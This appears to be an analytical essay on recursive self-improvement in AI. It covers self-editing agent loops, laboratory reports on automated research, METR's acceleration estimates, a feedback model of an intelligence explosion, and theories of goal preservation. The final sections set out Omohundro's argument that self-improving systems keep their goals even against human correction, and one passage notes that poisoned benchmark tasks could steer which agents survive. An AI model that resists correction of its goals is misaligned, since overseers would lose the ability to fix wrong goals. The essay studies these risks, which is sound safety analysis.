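# Risks of recursively self-improving AI and the case for analysing the whole system

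## What recursive self-improvement is and how far it has come

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement helps to produce the next. A model that writes training code for its successor is a simple case, if the successor then does the same job better for the version after it. The idea was a thought experiment for most of its sixty-year history, but it now describes, at least in part, how the leading AI companies work. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* summarises a stock-market filing in which Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Anthropic also described a feedback loop in which each version of Claude speeds up work on later ones.

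People disagree about how much recursive self-improvement matters. *When AI Builds AI* reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. It names automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise", and reports that others see only "a mundane extension of existing software tools". Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the same phrase for several different processes.

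### The idea before the systems

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes this line along with later versions of the idea, including one by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. In 1993, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and called the point after which old models of the world stop working "the Singularity".

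Good began with a machine that already outperforms people at everything. In a 2007 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, instead described a "seed AI", which is "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". It could start well below human level in most respects, as long as it could understand and rework its own design. Around the same time, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will serve its goal better. Such proofs are infeasible for almost all software that people use, and the design has remained theoretical.

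Actual development has been messier than any of these. Current systems help build AI even though they are still worse than people at important parts of the work, and they test their changes because they cannot prove that the changes are improvements.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Every version of recursive self-improvement contains an improvement loop, which repeatedly proposes a change, evaluates it, and keeps or rejects it. An updater proposes the changes, and an evaluator, which may be a test, a grader or a human reviewer, decides which ones to keep.

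The smallest loops change only the AI model's scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn the model into an agent. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper of that name. Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it is meant to improve itself by rewriting its own code, but it tests whether a change helps instead of requiring a proof.

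The system keeps an archive of coding agents. The archive starts with a single agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system then repeats the following cycle.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. High scorers have better odds, and so do agents with few offspring, but no working agent drops out of the draw entirely.
2. A language model reads the log of a programming task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. Suppose that the parent kept losing its place in long files. The proposal might be a tool that shows chosen lines of a file instead of the whole.
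3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming job and carries it out on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts tasks from a benchmark, a fixed set of programming problems with automatic tests. It faces a small batch first, and larger batches if it does well.
5. If the child still works and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score, even when that score is lower than its parent's. Later cycles may pick it as a parent.

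Keeping mediocre agents can help because a change that brings no immediate gain can lead to one that does. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks that the researchers used from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A comparison run in which the original agent made all the edits gained less. This result is more telling for RSI because it shows that the improvements helped to produce further improvements, which separates recursion from ordinary tuning.

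The underlying model, the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents never changed, so the gains came only from scaffolds that made better use of a fixed model. The loop has no check on its benchmark, so anyone who poisoned the tasks could influence which agents survive.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent of Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) uses a simpler rule, in which the best agent found so far makes the next edit. Its score on a sample of SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 to 53 per cent. Both systems rely on being tested on programming, the same skill they need to edit their own code. An agent that got better at reviewing scientific papers, for example, would not get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, addresses this by putting the agent that does the task and the agent that writes the modifications into one editable program, so that the system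 can also change how it makes improvements.

### Models that train on their own output, and laboratories

A different loop changes the model itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta had a model write several answers to each prompt and then grade them. They trained the model to prefer the answers it had graded highest, then repeated this with the new model. On a standard test of instruction-following, its win rate against a stronger model's answers roughly doubled over successive rounds, from 10 to 20 per cent, and its grades came to agree better with human rankings. The same model is both the updater and the evaluator here, and training changes both at once.

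The largest loop is a whole AI laboratory, where people and machines share the work and each cycle produces a new model generation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides this work into phases that the research group Epoch AI proposed: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. An AI system can take over almost all of the building while people still decide what to work on. This loop is much harder to measure than a benchmark run, but it is the one that could change the frontier of AI, because the laboratory has access to model weights, training methods and large amounts of computing power.

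### A notation for the loop

These loops differ in so many respects that a common description helps. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, supply one. They write the persistent state of a system at round $t$ as

$$S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the computing substrate on which the system runs, $A_t$ stands for the lasting parts of the agent around the model (memory, skills, tools, workflows) and $\theta_t$ for the model's parameters. The updater is $U_t$, the evaluator is $J_t$, and $X_t$ is the experience from which the updater works. One round has three steps. First the updater looks at the present state and past experience and generates a set of candidate changes, $\mathcal{D}_t$:

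$$\mathcal{D}_t \sim Q_{U_t}(\cdot \mid S_t, X_t)$$

The evaluator then guides the choice of one change, $\Delta_t^{\star}$, from that set:

$$\Delta_t^{\star} \sim \mathrm{Select}_{J_t}(\mathcal{D}_t)$$

Finally the system applies the chosen change, which gives the state for the next round:

$$S_{t+1} = F_S(S_t, \Delta_t^{\star})$$

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, $X_t$ is the log of failed tasks, $U_t$ is the parent agent together with the model that diagnoses the failure, $J_t$ is the benchmark, and only $A_t$ changes.

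$S_{t+1}$ is the state that the evaluator accepted, and the formula does not guarantee that it is better than $S_t$. It may be more capable, less safe, both or neither. The subscripts on $U_t$ and $J_t$ mean that the updater and the evaluator can also change from round to round.

Gong and colleagues then compare systems along three dimensions. Persistence is how long the effect of a change lasts, from a single session to later versions. Mutable scope is what the system may change, from its outputs up to its own evaluator and update procedure. Loop closure is how much of the cycle runs without outside intervention. A system can score high on one and low on another, and none of them measures intelligence. The table applies the three dimensions to the systems above.

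| Loop | Persistence | Mutable scope | Loop closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Edited code stays in the archive | The agent's code; the model, benchmark and selection rule stay fixed | Cycles run unattended after people choose the benchmark |
| Hyperagents | Edited code stays available for later rounds | The agent's code, including its method of making edits | Cycles run unattended after people choose the tasks |
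| Self-rewarding model | New parameters pass to the next round | The parameters, and with them the model's own grading | People choose the training recipe and the number of rounds |
| AI laboratory | Models, data and code pass to successors | In principle everything | People set priorities and decide what to train and release |

In this scheme, a chatbot that revises a draft but does not retain the revision makes a local improvement, while an agent that saves what it learned adapts persistently. Gong and colleagues reserve the term "recursive development" for systems that modify the procedures by which they generate, evaluate or admit later changes. They leave open whether this term applies to the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which rewrites its own code and keeps the result. The answer depends on how the rewriting affects later updates, which a rising benchmark score cannot establish.

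### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026, Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, drew a coarser distinction between weak and strong recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make more iron or railways carried the materials for further railways. Strong recursion occurs when a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Even humans do not qualify, since each generation passes on more knowledge but does not design better brains for its children.

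Ball concedes that weak recursion could bring faster gains in AI over the next year than anyone has yet seen, along with greater dangers in fields such as biology and cryptography. But he objects that people see evidence of weak recursion and react as though it were strong. He distinguishes the two by asking who specifies the tasks. If human researchers set them, in pursuit of goals that human managers chose, the AI is an input, however much of the work it does.

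The test is good, but it leaves a wide gap between its two categories. Unlike a railway, which never takes over any part of the decision about where the next line should go, an AI system can take over such decisions a few at a time, first by suggesting a fix, later the experiment, and perhaps eventually the research question. A laboratory could therefore move a long way from weak towards strong recursion without the change happening on any particular day.

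Anthropic and OpenAI define RSI differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration*, from November, defines RSI as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. RSI is therefore under way by OpenAI's definition but not by Anthropic's, though the two companies work in much the same way. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next (CityNews, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). A headline saying that RSI has arrived, or that it remains hypothetical, tells readers little unless they know which definition it uses.

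### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means AL4 on a scale Anthropic took from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem, decide what work is needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

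The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 task nodes. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the automation level. Claude was therefore used to assess its own contribution. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss as a quirk of grading, but the exact level deserves little trust. The 26 per cent figure is also a share of work and does not directly measure speed. A company can hand over a quarter of its tasks and go no faster if the remaining tasks determine the pace.

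No newer value of the index had appeared by 3 December, when Michael Sellitto, a policy head at Anthropic, was still citing the August figure, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). But in the autumn METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's internal safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI, which corresponds to doubling the reference pace. The company told investors on 2 November that it might soon meet this threshold, and on 10 November that the threshold should count as met. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian account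 of the filings, rightly adds that this does not mean that Claude can improve itself autonomously. The policy applies when staff either expect or observe such an acceleration.

OpenAI instead measures whether agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. In September the company declared that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. But over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. This fits Ball's reading, although the evidence is weaker than it looks because planning takes few words.

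By November, OpenAI had estimated that between March and October the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by task. Agents succeeded unaided in 79 per cent of cases when monitoring training runs, 35 per cent when launching them, and 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026), which may explain part of the rise.

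The most interesting evidence in the November report is about where ideas came from, which bears on who does the specifying. For GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae reports that some of the same group described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. These are a few employees' recollections of their own work, and credit for an idea that came out of a conversation is hard to assign even between humans. Still, a shift from weak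 towards strong recursion would appear first in the source of ideas, and these accounts show a small one.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) concluded that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This finding doesn't cover undisclosed systems, and Sellitto estimated that the laboratories' internal models are weeks, sometimes a couple of months, ahead of public knowledge. Sarma and colleagues also found no systematic reporting on how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or on how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. OpenAI's interviews give a first, partial answer to the second question for one company.

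The companies expect to go further soon. OpenAI aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028 that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk said in March 2026 that his company xAI might fully automate model improvement by the end of the year and no later than 2027, CityNews reported. Sellitto thought that models might train the next generation without human oversight "as early as next year" if nobody intervened, and called the prospect "extremely dangerous". All three forecasts come from companies with an interest in seeming close to the goal. Extending a curve from 26 to 100 per cent also assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first ones. OpenAI's own figures, with 79 per cent success at watching a training run and 25 per cent at writing serving code, give some reason to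 doubt that assumption.

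## How fast AI research could speed itself up

Speed matters to the risks of RSI because testing, defence and law all take time. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An outside study of the company in the same period took eleven weeks, about long enough for Anthropic to finish two of those models. If the gap between models shrinks much further, evaluators will be describing systems that the laboratory has already replaced. A bank that needs a month to repair the software flaws a new model can find would also fall behind, and a legislature that needs two years to pass a law would fall further behind. AI can help with testing and repairs, but it can do little to help people reach agreement faster.

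*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated research would compress many years of progress into months. Whether that could happen depends on whether each gain in speed brings about the next, and a small model can show what that would require.

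### A simple model of the feedback

Let $A$ be software efficiency, meaning the amount of useful AI work that a laboratory gets from a given set of chips. Better algorithms and training methods raise it. Let $L$ be the amount of research labour, and suppose that

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,L^{a}A^{-b}$$

The left side is the proportional growth rate of $A$, and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ measures the return to research effort, so doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by $2^a$. The value of $a$ is probably below one, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $b$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as $A$ grows. Each doubling of $A$ uses up some of the easier improvements and divides the growth rate by $2^b$ if labour stays fixed.

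While people do the research, $L$ depends on hiring. Now suppose that AI systems do all of it on a fixed set of chips. If $A$ doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. Substituting this into the equation, and letting $k$ absorb the new constant, gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{a-b}$$

Progress accelerates if $a$ exceeds $b$, because the extra labour from each improvement then speeds up research more than the harder problems slow it down. If $b$ is larger, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. If they are equal, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time.

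The difference $d = a - b$ also fixes how quickly the doubling time changes. The time needed to get from $A$ to $2A$ is

$$T(A) = \int_A^{2A}\frac{dx}{k\,x^{1+d}} = \frac{1-2^{-d}}{k\,d}\,A^{-d}$$

so each doubling takes $2^{-d}$ times as long as the one before. Take $d = 0.2$ and a first doubling of one year. The second doubling takes $2^{-0.2} \approx 0.87$ years, the third about 0.76, and so on. These times form a geometric series with a finite sum:

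$$1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-2^{-0.2}} \approx 7.7 \text{ years}$$

Under the equation, software efficiency therefore reaches infinity in under eight years. This is impossible, so some assumption must fail before then, but efficiency could still grow very fast up to that point. With $d = -0.2$, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, so efficiency keeps growing forever but the total time the doublings take has no limit.

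| | $d = 0.2$ | $d = 0$ | $d = -0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Ten doublings in total (about a thousandfold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Twenty doublings in total (about a millionfold) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

The three columns look much alike for the first two or three years. Someone inside the process would have trouble telling which one they were in, especially with noisy measurements. By the time the difference was obvious, the scenario in the first column would already be far along.

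### Chips, experiments and training time

Research needs computing power as well as labour, because ideas about training have to be tested on models. One way to include this is to replace $L^a$ with $(L^{s}C^{1-s})^a$, where $C$ is the computing power available for experiments and $s$ is the weight of labour in research. If $C$ stays fixed, the exponent that determines the outcome falls from $a - b$ to $sa - b$. In the accelerating case above, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$. If labour and computing power have equal weight ($s = 0.5$), the exponent becomes $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$, and progress slows down.

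More efficient software weakens this argument against an explosion because it also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If this effect were complete, $C$ would rise in step with $A$ and the exponent would go back to $a - b$. The size of the effect depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers have to test them at full size, and the frontier models they test against keep getting bigger.

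Training time sets another limit. In the accelerating case, the eleventh doubling takes three months and the twenty-first about three weeks. A laboratory whose training runs last three months could not keep up that pace by training a new model for each doubling. It could still improve its scaffolds, or the software that runs existing models, without waiting for a new model.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes a detailed case that software alone might be enough. They consider what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same. In their analysis, progress accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of research effort. The number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort is $a/b$ in the notation used here, so the condition is the same. Based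 on past efficiency gains, they judge a ratio above one plausible, but the estimates are uncertain and come from a period when people did the research. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham addressed the same problem in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), a note on a new paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research. METR describes the question as whether feedback effects could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

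### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the actual pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements of training and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

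The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR also had data on newer, unreleased models. METR dated each unreleased model from the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts it on the same timeline as the public ones.

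The interval is narrower than the evidence supports because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choices METR made in fitting the trend. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

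METR's conclusion is a judgement based on more than the index. Most of the project's staff thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The limit to well-specified tasks is important because a benchmark needs tasks with answers that can be graded, and much of research is deciding which task to attempt.

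METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If that share applies to the 1.9 figure, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have been going about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. This arithmetic is rough because such causes tend to multiply each other rather than add up. METR called the attribution substantially uncertain and thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about the share.

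### What the redactions removed

Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that there were redactions and where its findings depended on them, and it conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might have led to new disagreements even if it resolved some existing ones.

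Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other laboratories "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could add to the acceleration people are worried about. But it does not justify letting the company alone decide what to withhold, and Anthropic was then about to sell shares to the public. A government body or a second evaluator could have read the full report without revealing anything to competitors.

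Outsiders who see only a company's public report can underestimate the acceleration, as an earlier disclosure shows. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed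 the company's early-warning threshold.

METR disclosed that one member of its team had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that, partway through the project, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would not have changed the 1.9, but it would have helped show whether safety work is speeding up along with everything else.

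### Other explanations for the speed-up

Higher spending, rather than AI labour, could explain the acceleration, since a company that buys more chips gets better models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. But the published finding does not cover the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments or for running its research agents, and either could have grown faster than before. If so, a larger budget would explain some of the apparent effect of AI labour. Hiring may matter too, and one employee told METR that it was probably the largest factor.

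The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more interesting objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning (practice with automatic rewards) to work through a problem at length before they answer. Its models then began to improve about twice as fast, and kept improving at that rate. Nobody credited coding agents with that jump, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The rate at which Anthropic's models improved also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Since each company has sped up once, by a similar factor, perhaps Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

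Epoch AI likewise finds that the general acceleration in AI coincides with the reasoning models of 2024, and warns that tasks whose answers are hard to verify may not have seen the same gain. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to a normal pace look like acceleration.

The newest unreleased models do less to settle this than they might seem to. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures' analysis of that jump, allowed that Mythos might be an outlier. The unreleased models' scores largely rule this out and make a lasting change in the trend more likely. But nostalgebraist's account also predicts a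 lasting change of slope. A second increase, after the benefit of reasoning training had run out, would count against that account. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it lists them among the reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration.

The choice of index matters here too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and to tasks in which the model acts as an agent, while Epoch's gives more weight to progress in mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's version because he thinks coding matters more for starting a feedback loop. His preference is reasonable, but this weighting would also make the index most sensitive in the area where Anthropic has worked hardest.

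### Faster researchers and faster research

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR does. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. The figure was half that a few months earlier, with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, it had objected to a similar survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own research had found people poor at judging how much AI helps them.

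Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a true fourfold productivity gain would mean. Anthropic would be equally well off with its AI tools or without them but with every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, tried to estimate the gain from output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In a simple version of the calculation, if coding accounts for a third of the value of a researcher's work and the rest stays the same, eight times the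 code gives $8^{1/3} = 2$ times the output. The estimate holds only if new code is as good and as concise as old code, which is doubtful when a machine writes it. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

Even if individuals gain twofold or twelvefold, the company may gain much less. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. But each experiment still has to wait for chips, and people had presumably skipped many of the extra ideas for good reason.

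Under the feedback model, anyone who takes the employees' figures at face value should be less worried about an explosion, because those figures imply that a lot of extra labour produces rather little progress. Suppose that research labour grew twelvefold and the pace of progress doubled as a result. If we ignore the rising difficulty of ideas, $12^a = 2$, so $a$ is only about 0.28, and acceleration could sustain itself only if $b$ were smaller than that. If labour actually grew fourfold for the same doubling of pace, $a$ is 0.5 and the condition is easier to meet.

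### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it was not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Mowshowitz finds the result alarming and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that near-full automation was plausible by the end of 2027. Past forecasts give some support to his alarm. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

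Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that such forecasts rest on the wrong data. Many of them extend METR's chart of time horizons, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Some project that by next year AI should be able to do work that takes a person years. Naam compares this with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the systems manage much shorter tasks. He also says the gap is widening, because the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than predicted by either the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid takeoff. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that are tidier than real work and that a program can mark right or wrong.

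This is strong evidence that a benchmark horizon does not describe what AI can do in an office. It is weaker evidence about the rate of change, because the slow growth that Naam reports at OpenAI covers only June to October, at a single success rate. He also uses little data from Anthropic, because the company has not released anything as detailed. He and METR could both be right, because AI may be poor at long, untidy projects but still useful enough on short tasks to double the pace of a laboratory staffed by people.

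The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts that automated researchers could overcome the weaknesses of current models. AI companies pay experts to build training exercises for one skill after another, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel argues that this would be a waste of money if models were about to learn on the job as people do. Some people answer that the exercises are meant only to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which will then work out how to make machines learn properly. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century. But he wrote this before most of the acceleration that METR measured. His argument is also about where the process ends, and the feedback model does not require human-like learning, only that AI keeps finding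 ways to make AI software more efficient, a narrower skill that is easier to grade.

Whether $a$ exceeds $b$ is unknown, and a doubled pace of progress does not settle the question. When AI joins a human research staff, total labour rises steeply for a while, and progress speeds up even if $b$ is larger. Once AI does nearly all the work, that source of extra labour is used up, and only then does the sign of $a - b$ determine whether the pace keeps rising or falls back. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them, so Anthropic is still in the first phase. The best early evidence would be a record of how much algorithmic progress each increase in labour and experiments has produced, but Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress.

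## Whether a system can keep its goals when it changes itself

The feedback model describes how capable each successor is but leaves out what goal it pursues. A system that changes itself many times could end up with a goal that neither its developers nor its first version would have chosen. It could also keep its original goal through every change, even when people try to correct that goal because it was wrong. Theorists worked on both dangers long before any system could usefully edit its own code. Most of them studied ideal agents, which have an explicit goal and choose the actions they predict will serve it best.

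### Why a system would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and preserve their goals. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

A robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to improve its code, because better search would win it more games. It also has a reason to make sure that later versions keep this goal, because a version that aimed to win at checkers instead would win fewer games of chess. If the robot had both goals, it would have to settle how much each is worth. Omohundro argued in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) that self-improving systems will try to clarify their goals for this reason. They could do so with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number.

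The argument assumes that the system has a goal that extends into the future, that it can predict how a change to itself would affect that goal, and that it judges the change by the goal it has now. The last assumption matters most, because a robot that had already switched to checkers would judge the switch by its new goal and approve of it.

Even under these assumptions, a system may sometimes serve its current goal better by changing it. Suppose other agents can see what the system values and know that it would give in to blackmail. If it visibly changes its goal so that giving in becomes the worst possible outcome, blackmailers may leave it alone, and it may then achieve more of what it originally valued. Goal preservation is therefore a strong default, but it has exceptions.

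### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine turns that approval into a formal requirement. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the machine works as follows.

1. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function.
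2. The searcher tries out programs that write proofs. These programs can also propose a rewrite of the machine's code.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that making the rewrite at a given time $t$ has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching on:

$$E[\text{utility} \mid \text{rewrite at } t] > E[\text{utility} \mid \text{keep searching at } t]$$

4. If it finds such a proof in time, the machine runs the rewrite.

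The right-hand side covers everything the searcher might find later. A rewrite that brings a quick gain but blocks a much better rewrite later therefore fails the test. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and assuming they are consistent.

The machine may even rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. This protects the function its designers wrote, even if they intended something else. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action forever brings the greatest reward, the machine may delete most of its software and do only that.

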